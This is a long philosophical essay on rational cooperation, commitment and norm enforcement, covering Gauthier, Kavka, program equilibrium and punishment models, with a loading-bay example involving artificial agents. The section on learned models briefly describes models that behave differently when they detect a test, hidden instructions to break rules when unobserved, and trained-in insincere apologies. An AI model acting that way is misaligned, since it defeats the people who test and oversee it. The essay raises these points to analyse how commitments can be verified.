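Every agent can count on u'. A constrained maximizer gains u''−u' when it meets and recognises another of its kind, which has probability rp. It loses u' when a straightforward maximizer exploits it, which has probability (1−r)q. Its expected utility is

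u' + rp(u''−u') − (1−r)qu'.

A straightforward maximizer gains 1−u' when it exploits someone, which has probability rq, so it expects

u' + rq(1−u').

The constrained maximizer does better if the first expression is larger than the second. Subtracting u' from both, dividing by rq(u''−u') and rearranging gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1−u')/(u''−u') + (1−r)u'/(r(u''−u')).

If u' = 1/3, u'' = 2/3 and r = 1/2, the first term on the right is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 and the second is (1/6)/(1/6) = 1, so p/q must exceed 3. Constrained maximizers must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to fall victim to a straightforward maximizer they meet, so if p is 0.9, q must be below 0.3. At q = 0.2 a constrained maximizer expects 0.45 and a straightforward one 0.40, and at q = 0.3 both expect about 0.43.

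The payoffs at the bay, divided by 5, are u' = 0.2 and u'' = 0.6, so the threshold is 2.5 when half the agents are constrained maximizers. It rises to 6.5 if only one in ten is, and falls to about 2 if nearly all are. The disposition is therefore most advantageous where it is already common, which is a version of the difficulty Gaus raised about getting started.

The formula also treats r as fixed, although the other agents may be choosing their dispositions too. Mintoff finds this inconsistent, because Gauthier has agents respond to one another's likely choices when they decide whether to cooperate, but treat everyone else's disposition as settled when they choose their own. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the formula to allow for accidental exploitation and still found the argument defective. He thought it applied at most to a single actor entering a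 population of simple rule-followers who are not rational actors. That is a serious limit on a theory of human morality, but it matters less to a company that is adding an eleventh van to a bay where the other ten run software that nobody plans to change.

Even two constrained maximizers that recognise each other perfectly may fail to cooperate. A will leave on time if it expects B to, and B will leave on time if it expects A to. But as Mintoff points out, it doesn't follow that either will expect this, and each may wait for the other indefinitely. Defining a constrained maximizer as an agent that cooperates with constrained maximizers is also circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested tying the definition to something that can be identified independently, such as a readiness to return cooperation when moving second. At the bay, A would then leave on time for any agent that would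 leave on time after seeing A do so.

### Kavka's toxin puzzle

The main objection to Gauthier is that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. Suppose a company accepts a thousand euros from a rival to give its van a disposition to circle the block whenever a red lorry passes. Installing the disposition is worthwhile, but it does not follow that the van has any reason to circle the block once the company has been paid.

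*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) made the difficulty more acute. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

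A million dollars is worth a day's illness, but by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this tonight, and if you plan to change your mind after midnight, you do not intend to drink. The contract also forbids obvious workarounds, such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or agreeing to give your fortune to a political party you dislike if you fail to drink.

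Kavka concluded that intentions are only partly under voluntary control, because they depend on reasons for the intended action. A reward for having an intention therefore can't produce it if there is no reason to act. A is in a similar position at the bay. It has a good reason to intend to leave on time, because B will then cooperate, but once B has left, A will have a reason to stay, since staying will gain it two parcels. If A can foresee this, it is unclear how it can form the intention to leave.

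MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, summarises Gauthier as arguing that it is rational to acquire the moral disposition, and that once an agent has it, it is rational to act morally towards similar agents. The second claim depends on what a disposition is. If it is a mechanism that A cannot override, then A leaves on time, but not by rational choice. If it is a new preference, so that A now wants to keep its agreements, then leaving serves A's ends, but only because those ends have changed. In either case, A's original ends give it no reason to give up the two parcels.

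### Plans and resolve

Michael Bratman's theory of planning is a partial reply. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that agents with limited time and attention need to settle some matters in advance and not keep reopening them. A delivery agent that recalculated its round at every traffic light would deliver fewer parcels. So an agent can have an instrumental reason to stick to its plans in general, and A may have a reason not to reconsider its departure in the fourteenth minute.

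But Bratman did not think this makes it rational to drink the toxin. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), he considered how the agent would look back on its choice. Someone who planned to have one glass of wine and drank four will probably regret abandoning her plan, whereas someone who has the million and didn't drink the toxin will not. If A overstays unnoticed and delivers five parcels instead of three, it will have nothing to regret by its own standards. Planning therefore helps an agent that is tempted to act against its own lasting aims, but A's aims favour overstaying.

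Edward McClennen went further in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), where he developed his theory of resolute choice. A resolute agent picks the best plan it can and then carries it out, even if another action would look better when the time comes. In the toxin case, a person who will not drink at the end cannot intend at midnight to drink, so taking the money without drinking was never an option. The options are to drink and be rich or to do neither, and the resolute agent drinks. At the bay, the options are likewise that both leave on time or both overstay, and the resolute agent leaves on time.

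Gauthier later took a similar view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He proposed that an agent should carry out a plan if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Keeping an agreement at the bay passes this test, because A gets 3 instead of 1. But if A threatens to block the exit all day at great loss to itself, and B ignores the threat, carrying out the threat fails the test, because it leaves A worse off than if it had never made the threat. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both Gauthier's and McClennen's accounts of how rationally forming an intention relates to rationally acting on it.

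Gaus objects that these theories give up forward-looking deliberation. On the orthodox view, an agent treats each decision separately and compares the consequences that can still follow from it. When its fifteen minutes are up, a resolute A knows that leaving will lose it two parcels and gain it nothing. It leaves anyway, because of a plan whose benefits it has already received. Gaus thought that anyone who calls this instrumental rationality has changed the concept. According to Lister, Gaus allowed that the revised theories explain cooperation better than the orthodox one, but thought them less plausible.

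The complaint seems right about what A can work out when its time is up, since A should stay if instrumental rationality means choosing the best means still available. But this is no objection to being an agent disposed to leave, and such an agent does better among others that can recognise its disposition. Gaus could therefore credit evolution with producing rule-followers, because evolution does not select each decision separately.

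### Frank on guilt and anger

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that human emotions serve people's interests in ways that calculation cannot. One of his examples is a man with a leather briefcase worth 200 dollars, who would lose 300 dollars in earnings if he went to court to recover it from a thief. A thief can safely steal the briefcase if he expects the owner to calculate, but will leave it alone if he expects the owner to be furious and go to court anyway. The owner's tendency to anger protects his property, although acting on the anger would lose him money.

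Guilt works the same way for promises. If human dispatchers were sharing the last slots at the bay, and the one who moved second would find the guilt worse than losing two parcels, she would leave on time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that only the second party needs to feel this guilt. If the first party knows about it, cooperating is in her interest even if she would feel almost no guilt herself. An agent without feelings could therefore benefit from dealing with someone who has a conscience, but it could not use guilt to reassure a partner who had to go first.

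For this to work, others must be able to detect the emotion, and the person feeling it must be unable to turn it off when it works against their interests. If the dispatcher could stop feeling guilty whenever cheating would benefit her, her guilt would reassure nobody. Frank emphasised that feelings are hard to fake because people have poor control over blushing, tone of voice and some facial muscles. He also argued that people give too much weight to immediate rewards. Guilt and anger can correct this because people feel them at the moment of temptation, while the loss of a good reputation comes later.

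Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested part of the theory in an experiment published in 1993. Strangers talked in groups of three for about half an hour. Each then played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two and predicted their choices. About a quarter of all choices were defections, but players who were expected to defect did so more than half the time. People can therefore predict one another's choices better than chance after a short conversation. The result does not show whether they can detect dispositions well enough to meet Gauthier's condition, because the experimenters observed only choices.

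Frank did not expect emotions to eliminate cheating. Checking a partner takes effort, which is wasted when nearly everyone is honest. Suppose checking takes effort worth 0.6 parcels and guarantees a cooperative partner at the bay. An honest agent that checks then gets 2.4 parcels, while one that trusts everybody gets 3h on average, where h is the honest share of the population. Once h is above 0.8, trusting everybody yields more than checking, and cheats can do well until they become common enough to make checking worthwhile again.

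### Programs that show their code

Artificial agents may not need feelings to make a commitment. Kavka's contract rules out binding arrangements, but they are allowed at the bay. A company can write software that leaves on time whenever B has left on time, and lock it so that nobody can change it before the evening. The company reasons instrumentally when it chooses the software, but the software doesn't have to reason about gain. Frank's two requirements have counterparts here: B must be able to check the software, and A's owner must be unable to switch it off.

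The philosopher Peter Danielson explored this idea in *Artificial Morality* (1992) by writing programs that could read and run one another before they moved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, he managed to build a workable approximation of Gauthier's constrained maximizer, but favoured a different program, the reciprocal cooperator. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only if the other program would cooperate in return and would defect if it did not. With the payoffs at the bay, each program on the left of this table would get:

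| | Against its own copy | Against a program that always leaves | Against a program that always overstays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximizer | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Always leaves on time | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Always overstays | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as every other program in each column. It outperforms the constrained maximizer by exploiting programs that cooperate unconditionally. If the insulin charity had sent a van that always left on time, the reciprocal cooperator would have overstayed at its expense. So a company that picks the most profitable program will not necessarily pick the one that most people would call moral. Gauthier compared only two dispositions, and his conclusion holds only if no third one does better.

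The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz put the idea into a general form in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Suppose A and B both submit this program for a single meeting at the bay:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, leave on time. Otherwise, overstay.*

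The texts match, so both leave and get 3. If A submits any other program, B's program overstays, and A gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing its program, although the two will never meet again and neither program contains anything like guilt. But like the folk theorem, Tennenholtz's result also allows bad equilibria. With a similar pair of programs, A could toss a coin and overstay on heads while B always leaves. A would then expect to get 4 and B 1.5, and B would still lose by submitting any other program.

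Comparing texts is also fragile. If A's programmer adds a blank line, the programs no longer match and both overstay. Having each program run the other and copy what it does would be more robust, but A's program would then run B's, which would run A's, and so on forever. The two constrained maximizers waiting for each other had the same problem, as did Danielson's programs.

Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) by having each program occasionally cooperate without running the other first. Suppose each program leaves on time with probability 0.05, and otherwise runs the other program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, one of the nested runs eventually leaves on time without running another, after twenty runs on average. Every run above it copies that choice, so both agents leave on time. A program that always overstays would have an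 expected payoff of only 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 against such a program, compared with the 3 it could get by cooperating.

Programs can also use proofs to decide whether to cooperate. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), studied a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Suppose A and B both run such a program, and consider the statement "both leave on time". If there were a proof of this statement, each program would find it and leave, so the statement would be true. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. So there is a proof that both leave, and both programs find it and leave. This works even if different people wrote the two programs in different ways.

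The same reasoning can have unwelcome results. A program that leaves on time *unless* it can prove that the other will overstay sounds more trusting, but two copies of it will both overstay. If there were a proof that both overstay, each copy would find it and overstay. By Löb's theorem, it follows that there is such a proof. A company that chose between the two programs by how friendly they sounded would therefore choose the wrong one.

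All these results assume that the program an agent shows is the one that will run. If A's owner can replace the software after B has read it, B again has to guess whether A will keep its word. The landlord could deal with this by running both programs on its own computer and controlling the exit barrier, but the agents would then need to trust the landlord.

### Learned models

Many artificial agents now run on learned models, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. Even if these numbers are published, nobody can read them as they would Tennenholtz's two-line program, or find where the model decides whether to overstay. Proving things about the model's behaviour is also much harder, because programmers did not write it to follow stated rules.

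Even checking that two models are identical proves less than it does for simple programs. A model's behavior also depends on its instructions, its memory of earlier events, and sometimes chance. Two vans could run the same model while one had private instructions to overstay whenever the camera was off. To match Tennenholtz's example, the companies would have to disclose everything that affects the decision, which might include customer data.

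Another agent could run a copy of the model and watch what it does. If the copy leaves on time in all of 300 test visits, that agent can be 95 per cent confident that the model overstays on fewer than about 1 per cent of visits of that kind. But the result doesn't guarantee how the model will behave on other kinds of visit. If the model behaves differently when it can tell that a visit is a test, even a million tests might miss the breaches that occur on real visits. Testing therefore gives estimates of p and q, as conversation does among people, and Gauthier's condition becomes relevant again.

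Full transparency may not be necessary, though. In *Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues considered agents that see only a single number measuring how similar they are to each other. They proved that this number can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to each other's code, and found that simple learning agents could learn to cooperate using it. But the measure has to be trustworthy. At the bay, it would have to capture how the two models behave when they could gain by overstaying, and a company would have an incentive to make its model look more similar than it was.

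Frank's solution is also hard to apply to these models. A blush reassures people because few can blush at will, but developers can train a model to write a convincing apology regardless of what it will do next. The model's internal activity might be a better signal, but inspectors would need to know what it meant and that training had not shaped it to mislead them.

Companies can avoid some of these problems by keeping the commitment outside the model. The model could plan the round while a few lines of ordinary code drove the van out of the bay after fifteen minutes. Other agents could read those lines, and the landlord could check that they were running. As with a wired-in timer, the van would comply with the norm without following it as a social norm. This works because the rule is easy to state in code. It would be much harder to write code that stopped the van from misleading another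 agent about the length of the queue.

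## Following a norm for its own sake

Suppose four vans leave the loading bay within fifteen minutes every day for a year. The first has a built-in timer that it cannot override. The second leaves because the landlord's camera would catch an overstay, and the fine would exceed the value of the extra deliveries. A company has given the third van the goal of leaving on time, alongside its goals of delivering parcels and saving fuel, so the van gives up a few parcels to be punctual. The fourth van endorses the rule. It treats the fifteen-minute limit as a reason to leave, and would give that reason if asked why it had driven off half unloaded.

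The four vans have identical records, but different events would make them overstay. The van with the timer may overstay if the timer breaks, and the van that obeys to avoid the fine will overstay if the camera breaks. The van with punctuality among its goals will overstay if a delivery is valuable enough. The van that endorses the rule will overstay if it concludes that the rule is mistaken, or that something else matters more that day.

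### Hart's internal point of view

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described something close to endorsement in *The Concept of Law* (1961) and called it the internal point of view. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, contrasts it with the outlook of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because he wants to avoid its penalties. The bad man may obey every rule, but people who take the internal point of view also criticise others, and perhaps themselves, for breaking the rule. They regard this criticism as legitimate and use words such as "ought" and "wrong" to express it. The bad man sees overstaying at the bay only as likely to bring a fine, while someone who accepts the limit also sees it as a ground for complaint.

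Hart described accepting a rule as a standing disposition to use it as a guide to one's own conduct and as a standard for criticism. He did not think acceptance involved any particular feeling of compulsion, and nothing in his description obviously excludes a machine. But he also thought people could accept a rule for almost any reason, including long-term self-interest, and Shapiro adds that judges might apply the law simply to collect their pay. Hart's acceptance is therefore broader than endorsement, which excludes treating a norm only as a means to something else. A van might accept the limit as a policy that wins it customers, but it would endorse the limit only if it also gave the limit some weight apart from winning customers.

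Hart's attitude also combines two preferences, and an agent can have one without the other. Baurmann (2009), in *The Internal Point of View as a Rational Choice?*, distinguishes wanting a rule to be a standard for other people from wanting it to be a standard for oneself. Every van at the bay has a reason to want the other nine to leave on time, including the one that would overstay as soon as the camera broke. A van's complaints about other vans' overstays are therefore little evidence that it endorses the limit for itself.

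### Making the norm a goal

The simplest way to make a van keep the rule without an ulterior motive is to make keeping it one of the van's goals. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) find this idea behind much recent work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the highest total reward. Designers express moral good and evil as numbers, either in a separate reward or as part of the overall one, then train the agent with the usual methods.

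Suppose a company gives its van 1 point per extra parcel and deducts 3 points for each overstay. If the other van leaves on time, overstaying now brings 5 − 3 = 2 points, and leaving brings 3. If the other van overstays, overstaying brings 1 − 3 = −2 points, and leaving brings 0. The van therefore does better by leaving on time, whatever the other van does. This is true even on the bay's last day and when nobody is watching, when an agent that cared only about parcels had no reason to keep the rule. To keep it, the van needs only the ability to choose the best means to its ends, not guilt or fear of punishment.

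However, the van will still break the rule when it gains more than the penalty takes away. If an overstay would one day bring four extra parcels instead of two, the van will take the 3-point penalty and stay. Knoks and Slavkovik describe a similar trade-off in a system that Noothigattu and colleagues built to play the video game Pac-Man. The system learned one way of playing that earned the most points and learned another from demonstrations that avoided eating ghosts. A third component switched between the two. Depending on how the designers set the trade-off, Pac-Man either left the ghosts alone or scored more points.

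The company could raise the penalty to 1,000, but the van would avoid even a small risk of overstaying. If a lorry has a 1 per cent chance of blocking the exit and keeping the van in the bay too long, the expected penalty is 10 points. Entering the bay would gain the van at most 5 points, so it would never enter. Ranking the goals instead of adding them up would make the van even more cautious. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, whose work Knoks and Slavkovik also discuss, train agents to maximise the most important reward first, then the next. If avoiding overstays came first, any chance of a blocked exit, however small, would keep the van away.

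A designer could also treat the limit as a constraint. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes transient goals, such as parking, which an agent completes and sets aside, from invariant goals, such as avoiding collisions, which it must always respect. The designer could make the limit an invariant goal with an exception for blocked exits. But the van would need other exceptions, for example when a pedestrian steps in front of it in the fifteenth minute, and the designer would have to anticipate them all.

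Knoks and Slavkovik argue that a fixed ranking also misrepresents moral reasons, because their relative importance depends on the situation. In their example, someone on the way to a promised dinner with a friend sees a child drowning. The child's life matters more than the promise, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare. The promise still counts after the rescue, since it explains why the rescuer feels a need to apologise to the friend. If the insulin charity's van stays for an urgent delivery and its total reward is positive, that total doesn't show that it owes the waiting vans an explanation. Separate rewards for separate considerations would preserve this information, but the van would still have to use it.

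Goals can also fail in cases their designers did not foresee. Suppose one company sends two vans that take turns at the bay, each leaving after fifteen minutes just as the other arrives. Both vans obey the limit, but the company occupies the bay all morning. It is difficult to state a goal precisely enough to prevent such results, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the King Midas problem. His solution, as Wright and Sparks (2023) explain in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to ask. Wright and Sparks object that what people want may not be good. If the vans asked their owner, for example, the owner might be happy to keep occupying the bay.

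Wright and Sparks conclude that machines should also be able to judge which ends are worth pursuing. Some of the problem, though, comes from giving the van such a narrow goal. If its goal were to share the bay fairly, it could work out that taking turns in this way defeats the purpose of the limit. But it would first have to work out what fairness requires, which is already more than a search for efficient means.

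The most basic difficulty arises when the goal needs to change. Suppose the users of the bay agree to shorten the limit to ten minutes. A van whose penalty starts at fifteen minutes has no reason, given its current goals, to adopt the new limit, because it would deliver fewer parcels and avoid no penalty. It also has no reason to delete the old limit, because it would then overstay more often, which is a loss by its current goals. The company could give the van the more flexible goal of following whatever rule the others follow and expect it to follow. But the van would then also go along with a change that let one company overstay every second day and left everyone else worse off. To tell a good change from a bad one, the van would have to be able to assess the rule as well as follow it.

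### MU14 and the man in the doorway

Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, describes an agent that can follow a norm for its own sake. He was responding to Allen, Varner and Zinser's proposal that the ultimate aim in building artificial moral agents should be to make them morally praiseworthy. His example is Maintenance Unit 14, or MU14, an imaginary robot that stores deliveries and repairs damage in a military facility. Its makers gave it beliefs about what is required, permitted and prohibited, along with a desire to act morally, but it can reflect on all of these.

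When a crate blocks a doorway, MU14 checks that it may move the crate, and moves it. Later it finds a doorway blocked by Frank, a large co-worker who is slightly drunk and in a bad mood and who won't let it pass. MU14 has a built-in taser. It forms three beliefs:

- **A:** Tasering Frank would be an effective way to clear the doorway.
- **B:** Tasering Frank is morally impermissible in these circumstances.
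- **C:** It is morally good to accept B as a valid judgement about A.

Belief A is about Frank and the doorway. Belief B evaluates the plan described in A. Belief C makes B binding, so B can override any reasons in favour of A. By holding C, MU14 endorses the rule against tasering Frank.

A second robot might leave Frank alone only because it fears punishment. It also believes A, but instead of B it believes that tasering Frank would be a bad idea because its superiors might punish it. Podschwadek puts this belief at the same level as B, because it too evaluates the plan to taser Frank. The belief can guide the robot without anything like C, since the robot already wants to avoid punishment and needs no opinion on whether the rule is binding. If the superiors stopped punishing robots, this belief would become false while B remained true, and the robot would have no reason left to spare Frank.

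The two robots differ because C gives the rule an authority that does not depend on the robot's other aims. The number of levels does not by itself distinguish them, since the fearful robot could also have a third belief, for example that it is sensible to let the risk of punishment guide its decisions. So an inspector who found that a van's software monitored and evaluated its own plans would still not know whether the van endorsed the fifteen-minute limit.

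Podschwadek does not assume that MU14 is conscious. For his purposes, a belief is a structure of information that has the same function in a machine as beliefs have in people. He also leaves open whether a basic desire or some other kind of commitment might motivate MU14 to act on its beliefs. People rarely reason through three levels before deciding not to taser someone, but Podschwadek thinks it is enough that they *could* question the rules they have learned.

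### Praiseworthy or guaranteed

If MU14 can decide by reflection to endorse a rule, it can also decide to reject it. Podschwadek thinks it might soon find reasons to, because moral rules are incomplete and sometimes inconsistent. It might respond by improving the rules, giving other considerations more weight, or abandoning morality altogether. Its makers could try to prevent this by making it unable to revise its moral beliefs by reasoning, though Podschwadek is unsure whether this is technically possible. If it is, the robot would be safe, but it would be a good moral agent only in the sense that it performs its function well, as a sharp knife does. It would not be praiseworthy, since Podschwadek holds that we praise agents for doing right only when they could have done otherwise.

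Podschwadek concludes that nobody can build an agent that is both praiseworthy and certain to comply. But an agent can be able to reject a norm and still be unlikely to do so. Many people are able to think about hurting a child for money, and would refuse every time. Podschwadek suggests that society might accept a small risk of robots turning amoral, as it accepts the risk of flying.

His conclusion also depends on where the safeguard is. Suppose a van endorses the limit and leaves after fourteen minutes, and the landlord has installed a winch that would have dragged it out after fifteen. The winch guarantees compliance but never has to run, so the van seems to deserve as much credit for leaving as it would without the winch. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used cases like this in 1969 to argue that people can be responsible for actions they could not have avoided. If he was right, praiseworthiness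 conflicts only with safeguards that interfere with the agent's reasoning. But a winch can enforce only rules that engineers can state precisely, and the rules about how to treat a drunken colleague can't be stated that way.

### From commitment to self-criticism

Suppose MU14 holds belief C and tasers Frank anyway. Whether it ever really endorsed the rule may depend on what it does next, according to an argument from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami. In *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (2010), he distinguishes commitments from dispositions. A desire to smoke may be an urge, which is a disposition, or a judgement that one ought to smoke, which is a commitment. If someone never smoked when the urge should have led her to, we would doubt that she had the urge. But people can keep a commitment even if they often fail to live up to it.

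Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, takes up this distinction to ask when an AI system could be responsible for what it does. Applied to endorsement, the argument runs:

1. An agent that endorses a norm is committed to it, and does not merely tend to do what it requires.
2. An agent can be committed to a norm and still break it, even often.
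3. So something other than its record must distinguish a committed agent that fails from an agent that is not committed.
4. The difference is that a committed agent, when it becomes aware of a failure, is prepared to criticise itself or accept criticism, and to try to do better.
5. To be prepared to criticise oneself or accept criticism is to be prepared to have a reactive attitude.
6. So an agent that endorses a norm is prepared to have at least one reactive attitude.

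If the argument is sound, endorsement cannot replace blame, because endorsing a norm involves being ready to blame oneself or to accept blame from others.

Bilgrami supports the first premise by adapting G. E. Moore's open-question argument. A van disposed to leave after fifteen minutes could still sensibly ask whether it *ought* to leave, but nobody who understands the words can sensibly ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. The second and third premises are plausible in the case of the bay. Two vans may each have overstayed on thirty of the last hundred days, one because it keeps misjudging how long unloading takes and the other because it stays whenever the parcels are valuable enough.

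One objection to the fourth premise is that being prepared to respond to failure is itself only a disposition. Bilgrami allows that having a commitment may include a disposition to try to do better, but he denies that commitments reduce to dispositions. Fleig-Goldstein gives the example of someone who is disposed to *become* a compulsive social media user but does not think they ought to live that way. The agent must therefore see its new conduct as better by the standard of the norm, which requires something like MU14's belief C.

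Calvin Normore raised another difficulty in his reply to Bilgrami. He thought he had commitments to his family that he had never undertaken, and others that he had undertaken but did not acknowledge. In this sense, a son who rejects all criticism for neglecting his parents may still be committed to them. But this shows only that he has an obligation, and people can have obligations they do not endorse. The fourth premise is more plausible as a claim about endorsement.

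The fifth premise is the weakest, because the self-criticism that every commitment requires seems too general to count as guilt. Bilgrami regards beliefs as commitments too. Someone who believes that there is a table in front of her is committed to believing that she will hurt herself if she runs hard into it. If she overlooks this, she should correct herself, but she has no reason to feel guilty. Strawson described reactive attitudes as responses to the good or ill will that people show one another. Thomas Baldwin objected that Bilgrami's account could not capture the demands for good will that people make on each other.

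Defenders of the argument could limit it to moral norms. An agent that breaks a moral norm has usually wronged someone, so an accurate self-criticism would have to mention how little regard it showed for that person. The content of the self-criticism would then be much closer to that of guilt, but this does not settle whether the agent must feel anything.

### Correction without feeling

Suppose a van has no feelings but believes that the fifteen-minute limit is binding. When it overstays, it records that it broke the limit and held up three other vans, even if nobody noticed and it delivered more parcels as a result. It accepts accurate complaints and disputes inaccurate ones, for example by showing that a lorry blocked the exit. It then looks for the fault in its planning and corrects it, although this will mean fewer deliveries. A thermostat also corrects its errors, but it can't dispute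 a complaint or consider whether twenty degrees is the right temperature.

This van seems to satisfy the fourth premise, since it criticises itself, accepts criticism and tries to do better, all without emotion. Hart's description does not exclude it, because he required a critical attitude towards conduct but no particular feeling. The van also does more than look sorry, which an agent can do without showing any sign that it has recognised its own mistake. Fleig-Goldstein notes that some image generators, asked for a room with no elephant, draw an elephant, apologise, and draw another. Dogs give their owners a guilty look when they expect a scolding, whether or not they have done anything wrong.

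Fleig-Goldstein goes further and proposes a test of commitment that does not mention attitudes. It tests for what he calls meta-reflection, the capacity to keep doing as well as one's limitations allow when those limitations change. Researchers make a goal harder or easier to achieve and see whether the system adapts. He calls one agent's commitment stronger than another's if it fails only under conditions where the other also fails, but not under all of them. For example, some vegans eat meat when a restaurant offers nothing else, some only when they are starving, and some not even then. If two agents fail under different conditions, their commitments may not be comparable. In one of his examples, OpenAI's early language model GPT-3 would correctly add 3 and 3, then agree that the answer was 7 if a user said so. The later GPT-4 kept the correct answer, which he counts as evidence of a limited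 commitment to getting the answer right.

The test is useful because researchers can apply it without knowing what a system believes or feels. But it does not show whether the system endorses the norm. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a machine that recycles only to deceive people is committed to recycling, as a step towards a further goal. He is even willing to say that a stream finding its way downhill around obstacles has a very weak commitment. By this standard, the van that leaves on time to avoid the fine is committed to the fifteen-minute limit, as long as it keeps finding ways to do so when the traffic gets worse.

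A more specific test would remove the van's other reasons for complying, one at a time. If the van still leaves on time when the camera is off, the log is blank and the bay is about to close for good, neither the fine nor its reputation would explain it. The van might still have punctuality as a fixed goal. To rule that out, the testers could give it good arguments for a ten-minute limit and bad arguments for letting one company stay all day. A van that accepted the good arguments and rejected the bad ones would be assessing the rule as well as obeying it.

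Even a van that passed all these tests might not satisfy Strawson. He held that demanding regard consists in being prone to the reactive attitudes. If he is right, the dispassionate van applies a standard to itself but makes no moral demand. Hart's account does not support this further requirement. But it does require the van to criticise other vans that overstay, which may take time the van could spend on its own deliveries.

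## How punishment keeps a norm stable

The time a single van would lose by penalising overstayers may be reason enough for it not to do so. But whether the norm lasts depends on how many agents at the bay will accept that loss of time, and whether they do well enough to stay in use. Companies tend to copy the software that delivers the most parcels, so a strategy that does worse than its rivals may disappear even if everyone was better off while it was common.

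### Gaus's rule-following punishers

Gaus's evolutionary explanation of why people follow rules is an argument about populations. Costa (2017), in *Context Dependence in Gaus’s Evolutionary Account of Public Reason*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Agents that follow rules unconditionally gain from cooperating with one another.
2. An agent that follows rules only when this suits its own ends gets the same benefits at a lower cost.
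3. In a population of unconditional followers, such defectors therefore do better than the rest and spread until they are the majority.
4. If enough of the followers also punish rule-breakers, defectors do worse than followers.
5. While defectors are rare, punishers seldom have to punish, so punishing costs them little.
6. A population with enough rule-following punishers can therefore resist defectors, while a population of followers that never punish cannot.

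To see how many punishers are enough, suppose that a van that leaves on time gives up one parcel a day but shortens the queue, which lets each of the ten vans at the bay, itself included, deliver 0.3 more. If all ten leave on time, each gains 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2 parcels. If one overstays, it gains 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. A van gains 0.7 by overstaying, however many others overstay, because it saves one parcel and loses only the 0.3 it would have gained from leaving on time. Ten agents that care only about their own parcels will therefore all overstay and gain nothing. Economists call a benefit like the shorter queue, which everyone shares whether or not they contributed, a public good.

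Suppose some of the vans now punish each overstayer by holding it up at the next junction, so that it loses 0.2 parcels per punisher. With three punishers, an overstayer loses 0.6 parcels and still gains overall. With four, it loses 0.8 and no longer gains. But each of the four faces only three other punishers, so it could still gain by overstaying itself. Four are enough only because Gaus's punishers follow the rule even when they would gain by breaking it. If they too followed it only when they gained by doing so, it would take five punishers to prevent overstaying.

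The number of punishers needed also depends on how strategies spread. A company that works out what its own van should do compares 2 parcels for leaving on time with 2.7 for overstaying. But a company that copies whichever van did best sees a bigger gap, because one overstay also reduces the other nine vans to 1.7 parcels each. The overstayer is then one parcel ahead of them, and it takes six punishers to put it behind.

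Lister remarks that Gaus's model depends on assumptions about favourable conditions. One is that there are enough punishers. At the bay, three would achieve almost nothing. A less obvious assumption is that punishers won't be displaced by followers that never punish. The argument so far shows only that punishers can keep defectors out.

### The cost of punishing

Suppose that each punisher loses 0.1 parcels when it holds up an overstayer. A van that leaves on time but punishes nobody avoids this loss and benefits from the same short queue. Such a van is a second-order free rider: it keeps the norm but leaves enforcement to others. If companies copy the most successful vans, second-order free riders will gradually replace punishers. Once too few punishers are left, vans can again gain by overstaying, and the norm collapses. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out in *Why People Punish Defectors*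 that adding agents that punish non-punishers does not remove the difficulty, because these agents also lose by punishing and others can leave the work to them.

The disadvantage of punishing shrinks as more vans follow the norm. With nine overstayers, a lone punisher loses 0.9 parcels a day and deters nobody. With one overstayer, it loses 0.1. If every van means to leave on time but accidentally overstays one day in a hundred, a punisher loses an average of 9 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.009 parcels a day. A van that leaves on time, by contrast, loses one parcel a day whether or not the other vans are punctual.

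Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson built a model around this difference in *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* (2003). In their model, groups with more cooperation tend to replace groups with less. Without punishment, this competition can sustain cooperation only if the groups are very small, because defectors always have a large advantage within each group. Where punishers are common, second-order free riders have only a tiny advantage, so even fairly weak competition between groups can offset it. The model explains how punishment might persist in large groups, but a norm that nobody yet enforces still has to get through the stage when punishers are few and at a large disadvantage.

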